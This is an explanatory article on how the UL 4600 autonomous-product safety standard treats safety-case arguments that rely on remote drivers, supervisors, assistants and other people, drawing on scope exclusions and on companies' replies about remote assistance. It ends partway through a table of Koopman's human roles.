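# How UL 4600 treats safety arguments that rely on human operators and supervisors

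## What UL 4600 is and what a safety case has to show

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a voluntary American standard for judging whether a developer has made an adequate case that its self-driving vehicle, or other product that operates without a human driver, is safe. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit that writes safety standards and now publishes them as UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), issued the first edition on 1 April 2020.

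An assessor using UL 4600 examines the developer's safety case. The standard has no list of tests that a car passes or fails. UL (2020) stated at the launch that the standard defines no pass or fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. It also does not prescribe any technology, so a developer may build a vehicle with or without lidar.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces UL's definition to a British military standard, Def Stan 00-56. The claim is what the developer asserts, the argument is the reason to believe it, and the evidence is the data or documents that support it. *Evaluation Standard for Safety of Autonomous Cars* (Lee and Ihm, 2021) describes a process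 in which, before preparing any of these, the developer defines the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as roads, weather and speeds. The claims apply only within that domain.

Suppose a small delivery vehicle has an ODD of dry city streets at up to 25 miles per hour, and the developer claims that it avoids pedestrians. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives a two-part argument for such a claim: the vehicle steers around pedestrians it detects, and it stops if it can't. For evidence, the developer might offer steering and braking results from a test track.

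This argument covers only pedestrians whom the vehicle detects. The developer therefore needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that the vehicle detects pedestrians well enough throughout its ODD. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the December 2019 voting version of UL 4600 requires the evidence for a perception claim to include at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system missed) and false positives (objects it reported that were not there). A full safety case keeps adding supporting claims in this way until each branch ends in evidence.

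UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the safety case after launch, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in operation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes SPIs as a link between the safety case and what happens on the road. For the delivery vehicle, one SPI might be how often it detects a pedestrian too late to brake gently.

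Under UL's definitions, as Koopman and Widen summarise them, a thing is "safe" if the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable, and the safety case itself determines what counts as acceptable. A developer could therefore set a low standard and then make a sound argument that the vehicle meets it. UL leaves it to others to decide how much risk society should accept, and describes its own requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

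### Taking credit for a human action

In a safety case, taking credit for something means counting it as a reason why risk is lower. Developers take credit for brakes, spare sensors and good maps, and they can also do so for what a person does.

Lee and Ihm mention a developer who claims that washing the vehicle will keep its cameras clean. Applied to the pedestrian example, the argument is that the vehicle detects pedestrians because its cameras have a clear view, which they have because staff wash the vehicle every night. The safety case now relies on the staff. If they skip a night, the risk goes up and the claim about pedestrians gets weaker, even though the vehicle's software hasn't changed. The developer therefore needs evidence about the washing as well as the cameras.

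A safety case can easily take credit for a human operator without its developer noticing. Older safety cases also covered only a stated environment, but Koopman and Widen point out that they often relied on a human operator to stay inside it, as when a pilot declines to fly in extreme weather. Car makers take credit for the driver more explicitly. Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, they rate each hazard partly by its "controllability", meaning how well the driver or other people involved could avert the harm. Koopman and Widen call this potentially problematic for a vehicle with nobody at the controls. The developer of such a vehicle has to replace everything the driver contributed, including what the safety case never mentioned. UL's *Intent and key principles* gives the lack of a human operator to deal with faults as an example of the changes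 the standard is meant to address.

### Origin, editions and status

UL 4600 goes back to a UL event on 26 April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke there about the state of autonomous vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began discussing a possible standard with him afterwards. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and then chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, became the lead technical contributor.

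UL introduced a draft in March 2019 and had a voting version ready that December. After UL had received hundreds of comments, a panel of 31 experts approved it. The panel included people from companies building or supplying automated vehicles (Uber, Aurora, Argo AI, Intel, Nissan), the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, the Center for Auto Safety and several universities. Companies therefore had a vote on a standard that would apply to their own safety cases, though UL requires the panel to represent a range of interests.

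The second edition came out on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* (2022) lists revisions to the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also records a new requirement that an authorised operator or occupant be able to get out safely, on demand and without conditions.

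The third edition followed on 17 March 2023 and extended the standard to autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL had started on a separate truck standard, but the panel decided that trucks and cars did not differ enough to need one.

No fourth edition seems to have appeared. The catalogue of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) labels UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) "Most recent", and in August 2026 the catalogue of the standards seller GlobalSpec listed nothing later than March 2023 in its history of ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). In 2020 UL expected to revise UL 4600 about once a year, so the pace has slowed a lot. Engineers still use the standard. For example, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and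 Fan, 2026) pairs it with a newer international standard for automated driving.

A developer chooses whether to follow UL 4600. One that claims conformance needs both a self-assessment and an independent assessment of its safety case.

Anyone who registers with UL's online shop can read the current edition there for free, page by page. Downloads and printed copies cost money. The voting version of 13 December 2019 (UL, 2019) is also free for personal use on the Internet Archive. According to its description there, the "vast majority" of its content is identical to the first edition. It predates both revisions, however, so any clause number or phrase taken from it should be checked against the 2023 text. *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (Koopman, 2022) is an easier introduction of about a hundred pages, but it came out a few months before the truck material.

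### The item and the prompt elements

UL uses the word "item" for everything the safety case covers, which can include more than the vehicle. According to the published scope of the third edition (UL, 2023), safety may also depend on infrastructure, services and support processes, and all of these belong to the item if they materially affect safety. A cloud-based route planner is part of the item, and so is the nightly vehicle wash if the cameras depend on it. A developer therefore can't leave a weak maintenance process out of the safety case.

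The main chapters of the standard cover topics such as risk assessment, interaction with people and road users, autonomy functions, the product's lifecycle, and maintenance. Each chapter sets out its requirements in numbered clauses. The clauses have lists of prompt elements under them, which a safety case must consider or justify leaving out. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on freshly laid black asphalt. Koopman described the standard to Mobility Engineering as a list of "Did you think of that?" items.

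Each prompt element has a grade that determines how much freedom the developer has. Lee and Ihm explain the four grades as follows.

| Grade | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Follow the text to the letter. |
| Required | Follow the text to the letter, unless the nature of the item rules that out. In that case, explain why and adapt it. |
| Highly recommended | Follow it if possible. Omission is allowable in some cases. |
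| Recommended | Preferably follow it. Omission is acceptable. |

There are also "pitfall" entries, which warn of mistakes that are easy to make in an argument. Koopman and Widen write that, under UL's grades, adding up the risk of the whole item instead of judging each hazard separately is highly recommended. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* reports that SPIs are required where evidence concerns aspects of the item that are hard to reproduce, while measuring the developer's safety culture is only highly recommended.

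Developers do not have to act on every line of UL 4600's nearly 300 pages. Koopman says "you only have to do the stuff that matters", and the lists exist so that nobody overlooks it. UL calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever their own vehicle and ODD require, because a safety case that covers only the listed prompts could still miss the most important hazard.

UL also leaves developers fairly free to choose their methods. The description of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), names a few documents developers must produce, such as a hazard log, but leaves open how to compile them.

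### Leaving something out of the ODD

Under UL 4600, a developer who can't handle some condition may exclude it from the ODD, and UL expects this to happen often. The developer must then argue that leaving the condition out does not itself create unacceptable risk.

UL gives the example of a developer that excludes snow from the ODD. Unforecast snow may still start during a trip, so the safety case has to cover it. The developer argues that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. But a vehicle stopped in a snowy lane is a hazard, so the developer also needs evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk.

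In UL's other example, the developer uses maps and geo-fencing (a virtual boundary that the vehicle won't cross) to exclude unpaved roads. The safety case must also cover roads that are temporarily unmarked during repaving, and include an argument that the developer will identify such roads quickly.

The extra step matters because stopping, the natural fallback for a vehicle that has left its ODD, can itself do harm. Koopman and Widen recount that San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their operations, a count that later rose to 74 in the fire department's reports. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person, but they delayed responders and took up their attention.

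Exclusions can also make a safety case depend on people in ways that are easy to miss. If a dispatcher checks the forecast each morning and keeps the fleet in when snow is likely, the argument about snow depends on the dispatcher.

### Who still matters when nobody drives

UL 4600 assumes that no human performs or supervises the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. The item gets from a well-defined starting state to a well-defined end state without human intervention, although an occupant may choose the destination. The standard therefore gives no basis for crediting a human driver or supervisor.

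Sources differ slightly on which vehicles UL 4600 covers. SAE International, an engineering society, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 a human must take over when prompted, while at Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle never needs a human to take over. Mobility Engineering and Lee and Ihm both associate UL 4600 with Levels 4 and 5. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which he last updated in September 2021, adds the parts of Level 3 that do not involve the driver. He advises thinking about operating modes instead of levels, which better fits UL's scope text, since it refers to vehicles that "can operate" in an autonomous mode.

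People do not drop out of the safety case along with the driver. Somebody maintains the vehicle, loads it, rides in it or walks in front of it, and UL's scope covers what such people do and fail to do, whether by accident or on purpose, and whether it raises the risk or lowers it. Other people work closer to the driving itself, and for them the position is much less favourable. Those whom a safety case may need to discuss are:

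- remote drivers (also called teleoperators), who control the vehicle's motion from a distance;
- remote supervisors, who continuously watch the vehicle from a distance and must intervene unasked when needed;
- remote assistants, who answer the vehicle's requests for information, approval or guidance without continuously watching it;
- safety drivers, who supervise a system under test, usually from inside the vehicle, and take over when it errs;
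- maintainers, inspectors and cargo handlers;
- occupants;
- bystanders, including pedestrians, other road users and emergency responders.

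## Sorting human roles into those that can and cannot be counted

Whether a safety case may take credit for any of these people depends on what they do, and job titles are a poor guide to that. It can't take credit for driving or supervising. If anyone else's actions affect safety, the developer has to identify their contribution, but UL 4600 doesn't specify how to make sure that people make that contribution.

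These rules come from the scope text of the third edition, mainly clauses 1.2 and 1.4 and a list of six exclusions lettered a to f. The text has four lettered lists, each starting at a, so a safety case that cites "exclusion e" should also name the list.

The distinction between driving and other work has hardly changed since the standard first appeared. The Robot Report noted in April 2020 that UL 4600 had no guidance on human supervision or control, and UL's wording about human operators is the same in the second and third editions.

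### Does the person drive or supervise?

Someone who steers or brakes is driving, whether in the vehicle or at a console in another city. People who do only part of the task are harder to classify, because UL's scope text doesn't define how much is enough. SAE's definition of remote driving, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), covers real-time performance of "part or all" of the driving task. It also covers the fallback, which is the response when the automated system fails or leaves its ODD. By that definition, a person who only presses a remote brake pedal is a remote driver, and so is one who takes the wheel only after a fault.

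Supervision is harder to spot, because a supervisor may go a whole shift without touching anything. In clause 1.4, UL describes it as "taking responsibility for monitoring system operation", which emphasizes responsibility. A technician who watches the fleet's battery levels from an office isn't supervising the driving, but is a supervisor if the developer also expects them to notice a vehicle drifting out of its lane and stop it.

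One person can do both sorts of work. In The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, the Houston company states that its remote assistants do not perform any dynamic driving task. They confirm a truck's status, provide cargo and routing information, switch on hazard lights, and help to shut a truck down when a police officer asks. Giving an officer routing information is clearly not driving. Shutting down a parked truck isn't either, though stopping a moving one would come close. The company also describes the assistants as "actively monitoring operations". That would be supervision, whatever their title, if its safety case relied on them to catch driving errors, but not if they watch only to answer calls quickly.

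*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote roles by how information flows between the vehicle and the control centre. A person may continuously support the vehicle's information processing, replace it, or help only when one of its modules fails or produces an uncertain result. Under UL's distinction, continuous support and replacement are fairly clearly driving. People in the field disagree about whether the occasional help that remote assistants give is also driving.

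Even a role that involves no driving may not be safe to count. In clause 1.2, UL also assumes that no human intervenes in "other normal system operations" and that the item senses and interprets its surroundings itself. Suppose the small delivery vehicle can't tell a puddle from a flood, so it stops at each one and sends a picture to the office. The person who replies never steers the vehicle or watches it between calls. But the vehicle needs that person on every wet day, so its ordinary trips are hard to describe as free of human intervention. An assessor has good reason to question any argument that relies on a person to interpret the road for the vehicle on a normal trip.

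### Control from outside the item

Exclusion a covers modes of operation in which the "locus of control" is outside the item. The item can include parts outside the vehicle, such as the cloud-based route planner, but it does not include a remote driver. UL 4600 therefore excludes the overall safety of remote driving to the degree that that safety relies on a person to control, supervise or otherwise ensure it.

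The equipment around the remote driver stays in scope. The developer must still show that the vehicle responds properly to remote commands and properly transmits the data the driver uses. UL also lists communication failures as in scope, so the safety case should cover what the vehicle does when the link drops.

Suppose a remote driver guides the delivery vehicle out of a blocked alley. Under UL 4600, the developer has to show that the vehicle sends its camera images correctly and brakes on command. A different argument covers whether the remote driver notices a child in the image and brakes in time.

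Exclusion c puts out of scope any credit for a human contribution to the dynamic driving task. Its examples are human drivers, safety supervisors and teleoperators, along with their alertness and awareness of the situation. A developer therefore can't make up for a weak claim about pedestrians by adding that attentive staff are watching. The detailed design of a safe and effective console for a remote driver is also out of scope. Exclusion d applies the same rule to road tests of prototypes.

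Clause 1.4 of UL 4600 excludes the extent to which operators introduce or reduce risk. The standard therefore doesn't cover a remote driver who steers into a cyclist or one who prevents a crash. This can make a developer that hands its most difficult situations to remote drivers look better than it should, because the assessor doesn't examine how well those drivers cope.

UL's rule on ODD exclusions limits the benefit somewhat, because a developer that excludes blocked alleys still has to justify the exclusion. UL 4600 can't support "a remote driver takes over" as a justification. The developer could instead argue that the vehicle stops somewhere harmless and waits, and that this happens rarely enough to be acceptable.

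### When control changes hands

Exclusion b leaves out human factors during and after a handoff, meaning a switch that makes a person responsible for the driving. The developer may need someone who is available, able to take over, and able to keep driving safely with some of the automation disabled, but the standard does not cover how to ensure this. The item's own part in the handoff generally stays in scope, so it must transfer control properly and only when it should. UL gives two examples that divide a handoff this way.

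In one example, a vehicle carries occupants autonomously and tries to hand control to one of them during a trip with three seconds' warning, which its designers never intended it to do. The attempt is in scope because it violates the fully autonomous mode. Whether three seconds is enough warning and whether the occupant is a qualified driver are out of scope.

The vehicle would have the same defect if it gave a professional driver thirty seconds' warning instead of three, so the defect does not depend on reaction times. A developer that found this defect in its own vehicle could not answer it with evidence that most occupants cope.

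In the other example, the designers do intend the vehicle to hand over to a human driver in some circumstances. It gives ten seconds' warning, provided the driver is qualified, competent and aware that a handoff may come. UL divides the questions as follows.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Does the vehicle give the full ten seconds? | Is ten seconds enough in a particular situation? |
| Can a defect, such as a disabled brake pedal, keep the driver from regaining control at the right time? | Is the vehicle safe once the driver has control, and how far do driver-assistance functions then reduce risk? |
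| Do the designers intend a press of the brake pedal to start a handoff under specified conditions? | Is pressing the brake pedal a safe way, in human terms, to start one? |
| | Does the driver have the right licence, enough cognitive ability and the correct seating position? |

The in-scope questions are what the designers intended and whether the vehicle does it. Whether the design suits the person and whether the person is fit for the task are out of scope. If a vehicle is designed to give the driver ten seconds to take over but gives only seven, that is an in-scope fault, even if the driver took over without trouble. If it always gives exactly ten, it has no such fault, even if ten seconds is too short for anybody at motorway speed.

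The last row probably matters most in practice. The design allows a handoff only to a qualified and competent driver, but checking for one is out of scope. A developer could in principle show under UL 4600 that its vehicle hands over control faultlessly, without showing whether it would do so to a passenger who has never driven. The safety of the handoff depends on the driver's competence, so a separate argument has to cover it.

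If a vehicle still has a brake pedal and pressing it starts a handoff, a passenger might start one by accident, even if the developer plans no handoffs. UL 4600 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in its scope, so the safety case should probably cover accidental presses as well as deliberate ones.

### People who do not drive

UL's in-scope list of people whose contributions count includes occupants, pedestrians, other road users, cargo handlers, maintainers and inspectors, but not drivers or remote operators. Under exclusion e, identifying what the listed people contribute to the safety case is in scope, but specifying how to make sure that they do it acceptably, given human behaviour, psychology and limitations, is not.

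UL gives inspections as an example of such a contribution. Another is a person's ability to correctly perceive and interpret signals from the item, as a pedestrian might need to when a vehicle signals that it is about to move. UL doesn't prescribe a rota, checklist or training course for the nightly wash. It mentions competency frameworks, staff skill lists and experience requirements as potentially helpful topics for a safety case, but gives no specifics.

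Besides naming the contribution, the safety case needs evidence that the washing happens. UL 4600 lets the developer choose that evidence, so two conforming safety cases could support the same claim differently, one with signed worksheets and the other with a camera self-check that stops a dirty vehicle from leaving the depot. The self-check would usually be the better argument because it relies less on the staff.

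Exclusion f treats interface devices similarly. The developer must identify the devices people use to interact with the item and ensure that they are suitable and effective. UL doesn't specify how to evaluate them. For example, the developer would have to list an emergency stop button for passengers and make sure that passengers can use it, but UL sets no size, colour or test procedure for it.

The person using a device can therefore matter more than the device. The safety case may count a passenger's contribution when a screen tells them how to get out. When a screen shows a remote driver the road ahead, the developer can take no credit for how well the driver uses it, because the driver is contributing to the driving task. UL draws the same distinction when it lists "human-machine interaction (for non-drivers)" among the standard's topics.

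A further list at the end of the scope text covers matters that UL has no wish to redefine, because other standards and accepted practices already deal with them. It includes:

- the performance of the controls when a human operates or supervises the driving task, for which UL refers to the US federal motor vehicle safety standards;
- long-established procedures such as working car doors and child locks, or loading cargo;
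- licensing, training and qualification, which a safety case can count only as far as they give objective evidence of ability.

UL still expects the developer to refer to these topics in the safety case where they are relevant, and leaves out only the details. For a cargo handler who straps down a load, the developer would identify what goes wrong if the load shifts and then cite the existing loading practice, without needing to invent a new one to satisfy UL 4600. If that practice relied on a truck driver stopping to check the straps, however, the developer would have to find somebody else to do it, since the truck no longer has a driver.

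### What "out of scope" means for an argument

Human drivers and supervisors are outside the scope of UL 4600, but UL does not forbid their use or judge them unsafe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), for example, describes deployments in which a remote operator drives with a 360-degree camera view, a wheel, pedals and a headset for sounds outside the vehicle. UL also suggests that parts of the standard might help with vehicles that are not fully autonomous.

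A finding of conformance gives no information about the human part of the driving. The Robot Report quoted UL in 2020 as saying that conformance is "not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". UL expected developers to use the standard alongside other standards and test methods.

The developer therefore needs a separate argument, with its own sources, for the human part. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of how safety drivers intervened during remote driving, cites BSI Flex 1887, a British guide to the human factors of remote operation published in May 2023. For remote assistance, *When Stopping Fails* refers to a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. The AVSC defines remote assistance narrowly, as a person giving guidance to, but not directly controlling, a vehicle that has entered a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.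 A developer whose assistants also advise moving vehicles should check whether the AVSC's advice fits them.

The argument should also state where and when the human part applies. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* applies the idea of an ODD to remote driving, because the remote driving system's capability limits where it can operate. So a vehicle might be fit to drive itself at 25 miles per hour but to be driven remotely only at walking pace, and the developer would need to argue for each limit separately.

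Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella framework that other standards fit into. UL's scope text likewise lets a developer take credit for conformance with other standards and combine different kinds of argument. This flexibility doesn't override exclusion c. A developer may include its argument about remote drivers in the same document as the rest of its safety argument, and may base it on the British guide, but the UL 4600 assessment still doesn't cover that part.

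It also matters whether the human part can be separated from the argument. An assessor can test this by removing every mention of the person and checking whether the rest still supports the claim.

A delivery vehicle might drive itself on the street but rely on a remote driver to park it at the depot. Without the remote driver, the claims about the street still hold, and the developer needs a further argument for the depot. Another vehicle might avoid pedestrians because a remote supervisor brakes whenever the detector misses one. Without the supervisor, the claim about pedestrians fails in the very mode for which UL assumes that nobody is supervising. A separate argument about the supervisor might well show that the combined system is safe, but the vehicle's own safety case still wouldn't conform. The developer would have to improve the detector or narrow the ODD until the vehicle can avoid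 pedestrians without the supervisor.

### Why the line falls at the driving task

UL gives few reasons for drawing the line there. Its note on remote driving puts overall safety out of scope "due to human involvement in the driving task", which mostly restates the rule. UL's stated aim of dealing with the lack of an operator explains more, because it makes the abilities of an operator who is present a different subject. UL leaves out licensing and the controls for human drivers because it does not want to redefine existing standards and practices.

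UL also explains that the item's part in a handoff stays in scope because a vehicle that changes control wrongly can cause problems in fully autonomous operation too, as the three-second example shows.

Other reasons have to be inferred. One is that human supervision is hard to rely on. Koopman set out the difficulties of remote supervision in an October 2022 post on his blog, Safe Autonomy. Remote operators see and hear less than a driver in the seat, and may miss a siren or a burst tyre. Their commands arrive late, and the connection may fail. People are bad at the boring job of watching automation. Companies also have an economic incentive to give each operator several vehicles, and two of them may need help at once.

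Koopman did not offer his list as the reason for exclusion c. He was writing about how to test and operate vehicles, two and a half years after the first edition. The exclusion also does not imply that human supervision works badly. Someone who thought it worked well could have written the same exclusion, because showing that it works takes a different kind of evidence. Safety engineers can measure a vehicle's stopping distance, but psychologists are better placed to study whether a supervisor stays alert in the sixth hour of a shift.

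Another likely reason for the exclusion is that it protects the rest of the safety case. If developers could take credit for supervisors, they could defend almost any weak claim about perception or braking by saying that a supervisor would notice the problem. Without that option, they have to show what the vehicle can do alone. This seems the best justification for the exclusion, though UL doesn't state it.

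Dividing roles this way also has a drawback, which grows as fleets come to depend on remote staff. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) lists six roles that remote staff may play: operating, supervising, taking part in decisions, responding after an incident, standing by, and maintaining the vehicle. He argues that all six carry safety responsibilities. Operating and supervising plainly fall outside UL 4600, while maintenance can count toward the safety argument. Standing by is also outside if the person is waiting to take over the driving, because UL 4600 excludes the details of ensuring that a supervisor is available. Deciding whether a vehicle may move after a collision is harder to classify. A developer should therefore sort each duty separately, even when one employee has several.

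### The roles side by side

The table applies UL's scope text to each role. The entry for remote assistants is the least certain because the scope text does not mention them by name.

| Role | What a developer may argue within UL 4600 | What needs support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | The vehicle responds properly to commands and transmits data properly. | Remote driving is safe overall; the driver is alert and aware; the console is safe and effective. |
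| Remote supervisor | The vehicle is acceptably safe without the supervisor. | Any credit for watching the vehicle and intervening. |
| Remote assistant | If the role involves no driving or supervising: what the assistant contributes, and that the vehicle handles the assistant's input properly. | How to make sure that the assistant's answers are correct and timely; all credit for the assistant if the role amounts to driving or supervising. |
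| Driver who receives a planned handoff | The vehicle gives the full warning and hands over as its designers intended. | The warning is long enough; the driver is qualified and fit; the vehicle is safe afterwards. |
| Safety driver | Aspects of the vehicle that don't depend on how well the safety driver supervises. | Any credit for performing or supervising the driving during a road test. |
| Maintainer or inspector | What the person does, and which claims depend on it. | Methods for making sure that the person does it properly; details of skills and training. |
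| Cargo handler | How loading can raise or lower risk, with reference to existing practice. | The loading procedures themselves. |
| Occupant | What occupants contribute, including by foreseeable misuse; the devices they use are suitable and effective. | Methods for evaluating those devices; details of how to make sure that occupants act as expected. |
| Bystander | How bystanders raise or lower risk, and which signals from the vehicle they need to understand. | Methods for making sure that people read those signals correctly. |

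## Arguments that rely on remote drivers, supervisors and assistants

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies that operate automated vehicles. His office called the role of remote staff in safe operation "important and little-understood". The work described in the companies' replies ranges from checking whether a car is clean to steering it.

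### Remote driving

Some companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that nobody can remotely control the steering, brakes or accelerator of the trucking company's driverless vehicles. Tesla allows it in rare cases. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its remote staff may:

- talk to a rider over the car's audio system;
- change the car's destination or a waypoint;
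- nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed;
- take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph.

Talking to a rider isn't driving. Changing the destination isn't either, because UL's scope text lets a person choose where the item goes. Direct control is clearly driving. The nudge is less obvious, but a developer should treat it as remote driving too, because the person decides that the car moves and SAE's definition of remote driving includes people who do only part of the driving task.

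Some of the precautions Tesla describes could become claims within UL 4600. The car checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems before it accepts a command, and it enforces the speed limit itself. Engineers can test these functions on a track, along with how the car responds if the connection fails halfway through a manoeuvre. The overall safety of the car while a person drives it remotely remains part of the separate argument, outside the standard.

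Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, says it has no remote drivers. But its reply to Markey describes a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. Specially trained staff could prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. A safety case that counted on the tool would rely on something close to driving, because a person decides when the car moves, even without a steering wheel. The developer would do better to argue that the car can reach the shoulder on its own, or that the risk is acceptable if it stays in the lane.

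### Remote supervision

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman treats intervening without being asked as the key feature of a supervisor's role. The equipment matters less. A remote supervisor might have a replica steering wheel and brake pedal, or only a big red button that shuts the system down.

If a remote supervisor has a red button for stopping the vehicle, the developer can argue under UL 4600 that the vehicle stops when someone presses the button and that it sends the supervisor accurate images, but can't take credit for the supervisor pressing the button in time.

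Few companies say that they have remote supervisors. Waymo wrote that its remote staff don't continuously monitor vehicles, and Tesla wrote that its staff monitor a queue of help requests. Nuro's reply is less clear. It mentions "remote assistants who supervise vehicles", but elsewhere describes them as giving limited input when a vehicle is uncertain. An assessor who finds a phrase like this in a safety case should ask whether anyone expects these people to notice an error that the vehicle hasn't reported, which would make them supervisors.

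A developer may still employ supervisors as an extra precaution without relying on them in the safety argument. The evidence must then exclude the supervisors' effect. Suppose a fleet has driven a million miles with few crashes while supervisors watched and occasionally stopped a car. The crash record includes the benefit of those stops, so before using it as evidence that the vehicle is safe alone, the developer would have to work out what would have happened without each stop.

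### Two readings of remote assistance

Remote assistants are the hard case because UL 4600's scope text doesn't mention them. SAE defines remote assistance as "event-driven" information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip when it meets a situation it can't manage (quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). Whether a safety case can take credit for that advice depends on how one reads the scope text.

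Under what may be called the advice reading, the assistant supplies information and the onboard system performs the whole driving task. The assistance service is then an offboard part of the item, like a cloud-based route planner. The assistant has a non-driving role, like a vehicle inspector, and the developer may take credit for the assistant's contribution once it has identified that contribution and found evidence for it.

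If this kind of help is interpreted as driving, a person who judges whether a light is red, or whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus, is doing part of the driving task, because that task includes watching the road and responding to it. Exclusion c then applies, so the developer can take no credit for the judgement.

UL's wording gives some support to both readings. The note under exclusion a supports the advice reading because it puts offboard functions that "participate in control of a vehicle" inside the item, and an assistance service could be one of these. However, UL's only example of an offboard function is software. UL's list of people whose contributions count also starts with "including", so assistants could count even though they aren't listed.

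One argument for the driving reading is that exclusion c covers "the contribution of humans to the dynamic driving task", while exclusion d covers a human "performing and/or supervising" it. A person can contribute to a task without performing it, so exclusion c seems broader. It also mentions human situational awareness, which an assistant needs to answer correctly. However, the people it lists are drivers, safety supervisors and teleoperators, and UL could easily have added assistants.

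UL assumes that nobody intervenes in normal operations, so the more often vehicles ask for help, the harder it is to defend reading that help as advice. Koopman writes that operating experience has made remote decisions a normal part of running robotaxis. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, but it gave no rate. Aurora didn't give one either, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, called its figures confidential. An assessor would need the figures, because the claim that a vehicle operates without human intervention is much stronger if it asks for help once a month than if it asks on every trip.

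### The industry position

The AVSC, an industry consortium, published its best practice on remote assistance in November 2023, partly to clear up confusion between remote assistance and remote driving. In AVSC (2023), the system brings the vehicle into a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed what the designers built it for. These circumstances are called "triggers", and the vehicle can respond to them by asking a person for help.

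Koopman quotes the sentence in the definitions that matters most for a safety case, which is that remote assistance may deal with some tasks relevant to the trip but "cannot perform safety critical functions" like the driving task. Interiano, whose company led the work on the definitions, adds that the onboard system is responsible for the manoeuvre and alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

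Other bodies use similar definitions. The British standards organisation BSI (2023) excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. A proposal for international guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would cover cases where the system needs support for "tactical functions" while it continues to perform the entire driving task. It would replace a passage saying that the working group had not agreed on definitions.

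The companies' own statements follow the AVSC closely. Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its assistance programme and found that it followed the AVSC's best practice. Waymo added that its system doesn't rely solely on the assistant's input and is in control of the car at all times. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company said that the system can use or reject the advice. Its letter to Markey gave more detail:

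- A car may ask for help even when it can confidently proceed. Waymo calls this "a helpful safety redundancy".
- The system resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.
- Requests are not meant to help with avoiding collisions in real time.
- The system refuses unsafe path suggestions, and Waymo checks that it does so in every software release.

Waymo illustrates the refusals with a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

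The other companies gave similar replies. May Mobility wrote that its system must validate any suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. The robotaxi company Motional wrote that its vehicle typically stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, which the assistant approves or replaces. Nuro wrote that its system overrides input that could create a risk. Aurora has a safety requirement that a truck should stay safe if nobody responds to its request.

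According to Tesla's letter, its system, too, can drive without help, but remote staff are "responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" when the car asks for help, and they can change the car's path. It would be hard to argue in a safety case for such a service that the onboard system alone decides what is safe.

The companies' position creates a difficulty for the advice reading, although the two seem compatible. If a vehicle is safe without its assistants, as Aurora says of its trucks, the safety case doesn't need to take credit for them. A developer that wants the credit has to accept that the assistants contribute to safety. Waymo comes close to accepting this with its phrase "safety redundancy", because redundancy normally counts as a reason why risk is lower.

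### Koopman's six roles and his reply

Koopman thinks the question should be which of his six roles an assistant is filling, on site or remotely, rather than whether the assistant is a "driver".

| Role | What the person does | Remote example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one aspect of the vehicle's motion | Steering from a console |
| Supervisor | Watches the automation and intervenes unasked | Pressing a stop button when a car misses a hazard |
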